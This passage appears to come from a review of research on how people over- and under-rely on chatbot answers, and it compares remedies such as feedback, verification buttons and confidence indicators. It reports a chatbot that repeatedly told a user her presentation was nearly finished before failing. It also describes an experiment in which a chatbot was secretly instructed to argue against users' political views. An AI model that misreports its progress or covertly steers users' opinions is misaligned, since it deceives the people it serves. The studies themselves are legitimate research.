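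The six-question experiment provides the missing comparison, because Yazan and colleagues randomly varied whether the chatbot's first answer was right. The odds that people chose the correct option were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot had shown it to them. Some of this influence was reasonable, since a chatbot's answer, unlike a random number, is relevant advice.

In *Conversations over Clicks* (2025), a researcher who kept a journal of working with a chatbot describes accepting a nearly correct answer early on, building on it in later entries and discovering the mistake only when analysing the data. This is one person's experience, but it shows that an early error can last and that a user's notes, like a transcript, can preserve it.

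### Underreliance and continued use after errors

People also reject correct answers. In the six-question experiment, participants who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, which made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong but less accurate when it was right. General trust in chatbots had the opposite effect. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious would therefore lead them to reject more correct answers along with the wrong ones.

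Familiarity with AI did not consistently protect people from overtrust. In the six-question test, people who rated their knowledge of chatbots highly did better when the chatbot was wrong. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who rated their knowledge of AI highly were more likely to follow the assistant, even though they considered it less competent. Jones and colleagues found that self-rated expertise in a subject did not help people resist bad advice on it, but enjoying effortful thinking did.

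Trust may also matter less than it seems in why people keep using chatbots. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. They argue that these people kept using chatbots because they felt more able to act and shape their lives, and that this feeling often outweighed the chatbots' errors.

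One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot, which she credited with much larger improvements in her life. A medical student who received a false figure when asking for investment advice told the researchers that his trust couldn't be broken because he "never had it in the first place."

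These interviews explain why people keep using chatbots better than they explain why people believe a particular answer. A person can use a chatbot every day and still check everything it produces. The medical student had a low opinion of the system, but that did not make him check the false figure, which he noticed only after a long exchange. The study also recruited only daily users, so it left out people who gave up after a bad error.

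### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Repeated use does not automatically give a chatbot great influence over its users. Four weeks into their study, Velez and colleagues randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in a survey with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them about basic income.

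Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of change relative to how much people's opinions differ), while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects correspond to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a monthly payment of $1,500. The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero.

Velez and colleagues attribute the weak effect largely to a lack of opportunities. Even after they added an economic news story and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, 40 per cent of the covert group never met the argument. But this explains only part of the difference. If the whole effect came from the 60 per cent who did meet it, the average change among them would be

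0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

That is still about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in passing, at most once in a relevant session, while the open one argued about it directly. The timing also favoured the open conversation, because the survey came immediately afterwards.

A chatbot's hidden slant had more effect on people's opinions when they discussed the subject at length. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the shift was still 0.101.

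The study is good evidence that a trusted chatbot cannot easily change political views through occasional remarks. It is less reassuring about mistakes in answers that people ask for. A user who requests a hotel budget or a medical explanation has already chosen the subject and wants an answer, so the chatbot can give false information without having to raise the subject itself.

### Comparing the remedies

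The table compares the main remedies. The experiments measured different things, so the effects cannot be ranked by size.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each answer (Jones and colleagues) | An adviser that was always wrong misled 21% of people instead of 48% | Someone must know the right answer, and a previously reliable adviser misled 67% instead of 38% |
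| Warning icon (McVerry) | No drop in trust | Almost no effort |
| Button for checking a claim (McVerry) | Lower trust among people who clicked | An extra step, which nearly half took when it was optional |
| Web search beside the chatbot (Yazan and colleagues) | Visiting more non-AI pages did not predict accuracy | Time, and a search can return the same error |
| Stated confidence or sources (Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*) | Small changes in first impressions | People interpret confidence in different ways |
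| Deciding before seeing the advice (Yazan and colleagues) | 54 to 60% of those who had approved the budget still switched | More effort, and possibly more rejection of good advice |

Feedback has the strongest evidence, but it works by leading people to rely on an adviser according to its record. With a chatbot that is nearly always right, feedback would probably make users more accurate overall but less likely to catch its rare mistakes. Feedback is also often unavailable when it would help most. The woman planning her Lisbon trip would find out about the missing lift only when she arrived, and someone who follows career advice may never learn whether other advice would have been better.

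Verification tools can provide some of that feedback sooner, if people use them. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, the people who chose to click may already have been suspicious, so the tool may not have caused their lower trust. In the six-question experiment, checking seemed to be a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at sources other than AI for every question and 63 never did, whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

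People may also overestimate how much they check. In a survey reported in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68 per cent said they always verified factual content and 51.6 per cent said they always verified numbers. The survey and the experiment involved different people doing different things, so the gap between their results is only suggestive.

The choice of questions partly explains the poor result for web search. Yazan and colleagues chose questions that both chatbots and search engines handle poorly, and the chatbot's wrong answer was usually the most common misleading one in the search results. Searching would probably help more on easier questions. They also cite an experiment with medical questions in which searching the web reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, although people with the AI still did worse than people without it. In their own experiment, consulting another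 AI predicted higher accuracy, but mainly when the first chatbot was right.

Showing how confident a model is seems to require less effort from users, since they have nothing to look up. In a study of 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues tested several confidence indicators, including percentages, labels and cautious wording, as well as lists of sources. The indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy a reply seemed, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the reply was correct.

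Interviews with eight users suggest one reason such indicators are hard to design. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely it matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work, so she would not need to. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

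Having users answer first is meant to make them think before they see the advice. It does not guarantee independence, since everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered first and many still abandoned correct answers. But neither those experiments nor the flood-barrier experiment included a group that saw the advice without answering first, so they cannot show how much answering first helped. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier research suggests that making people think for themselves first takes more mental effort and can lead them to reject good advice.
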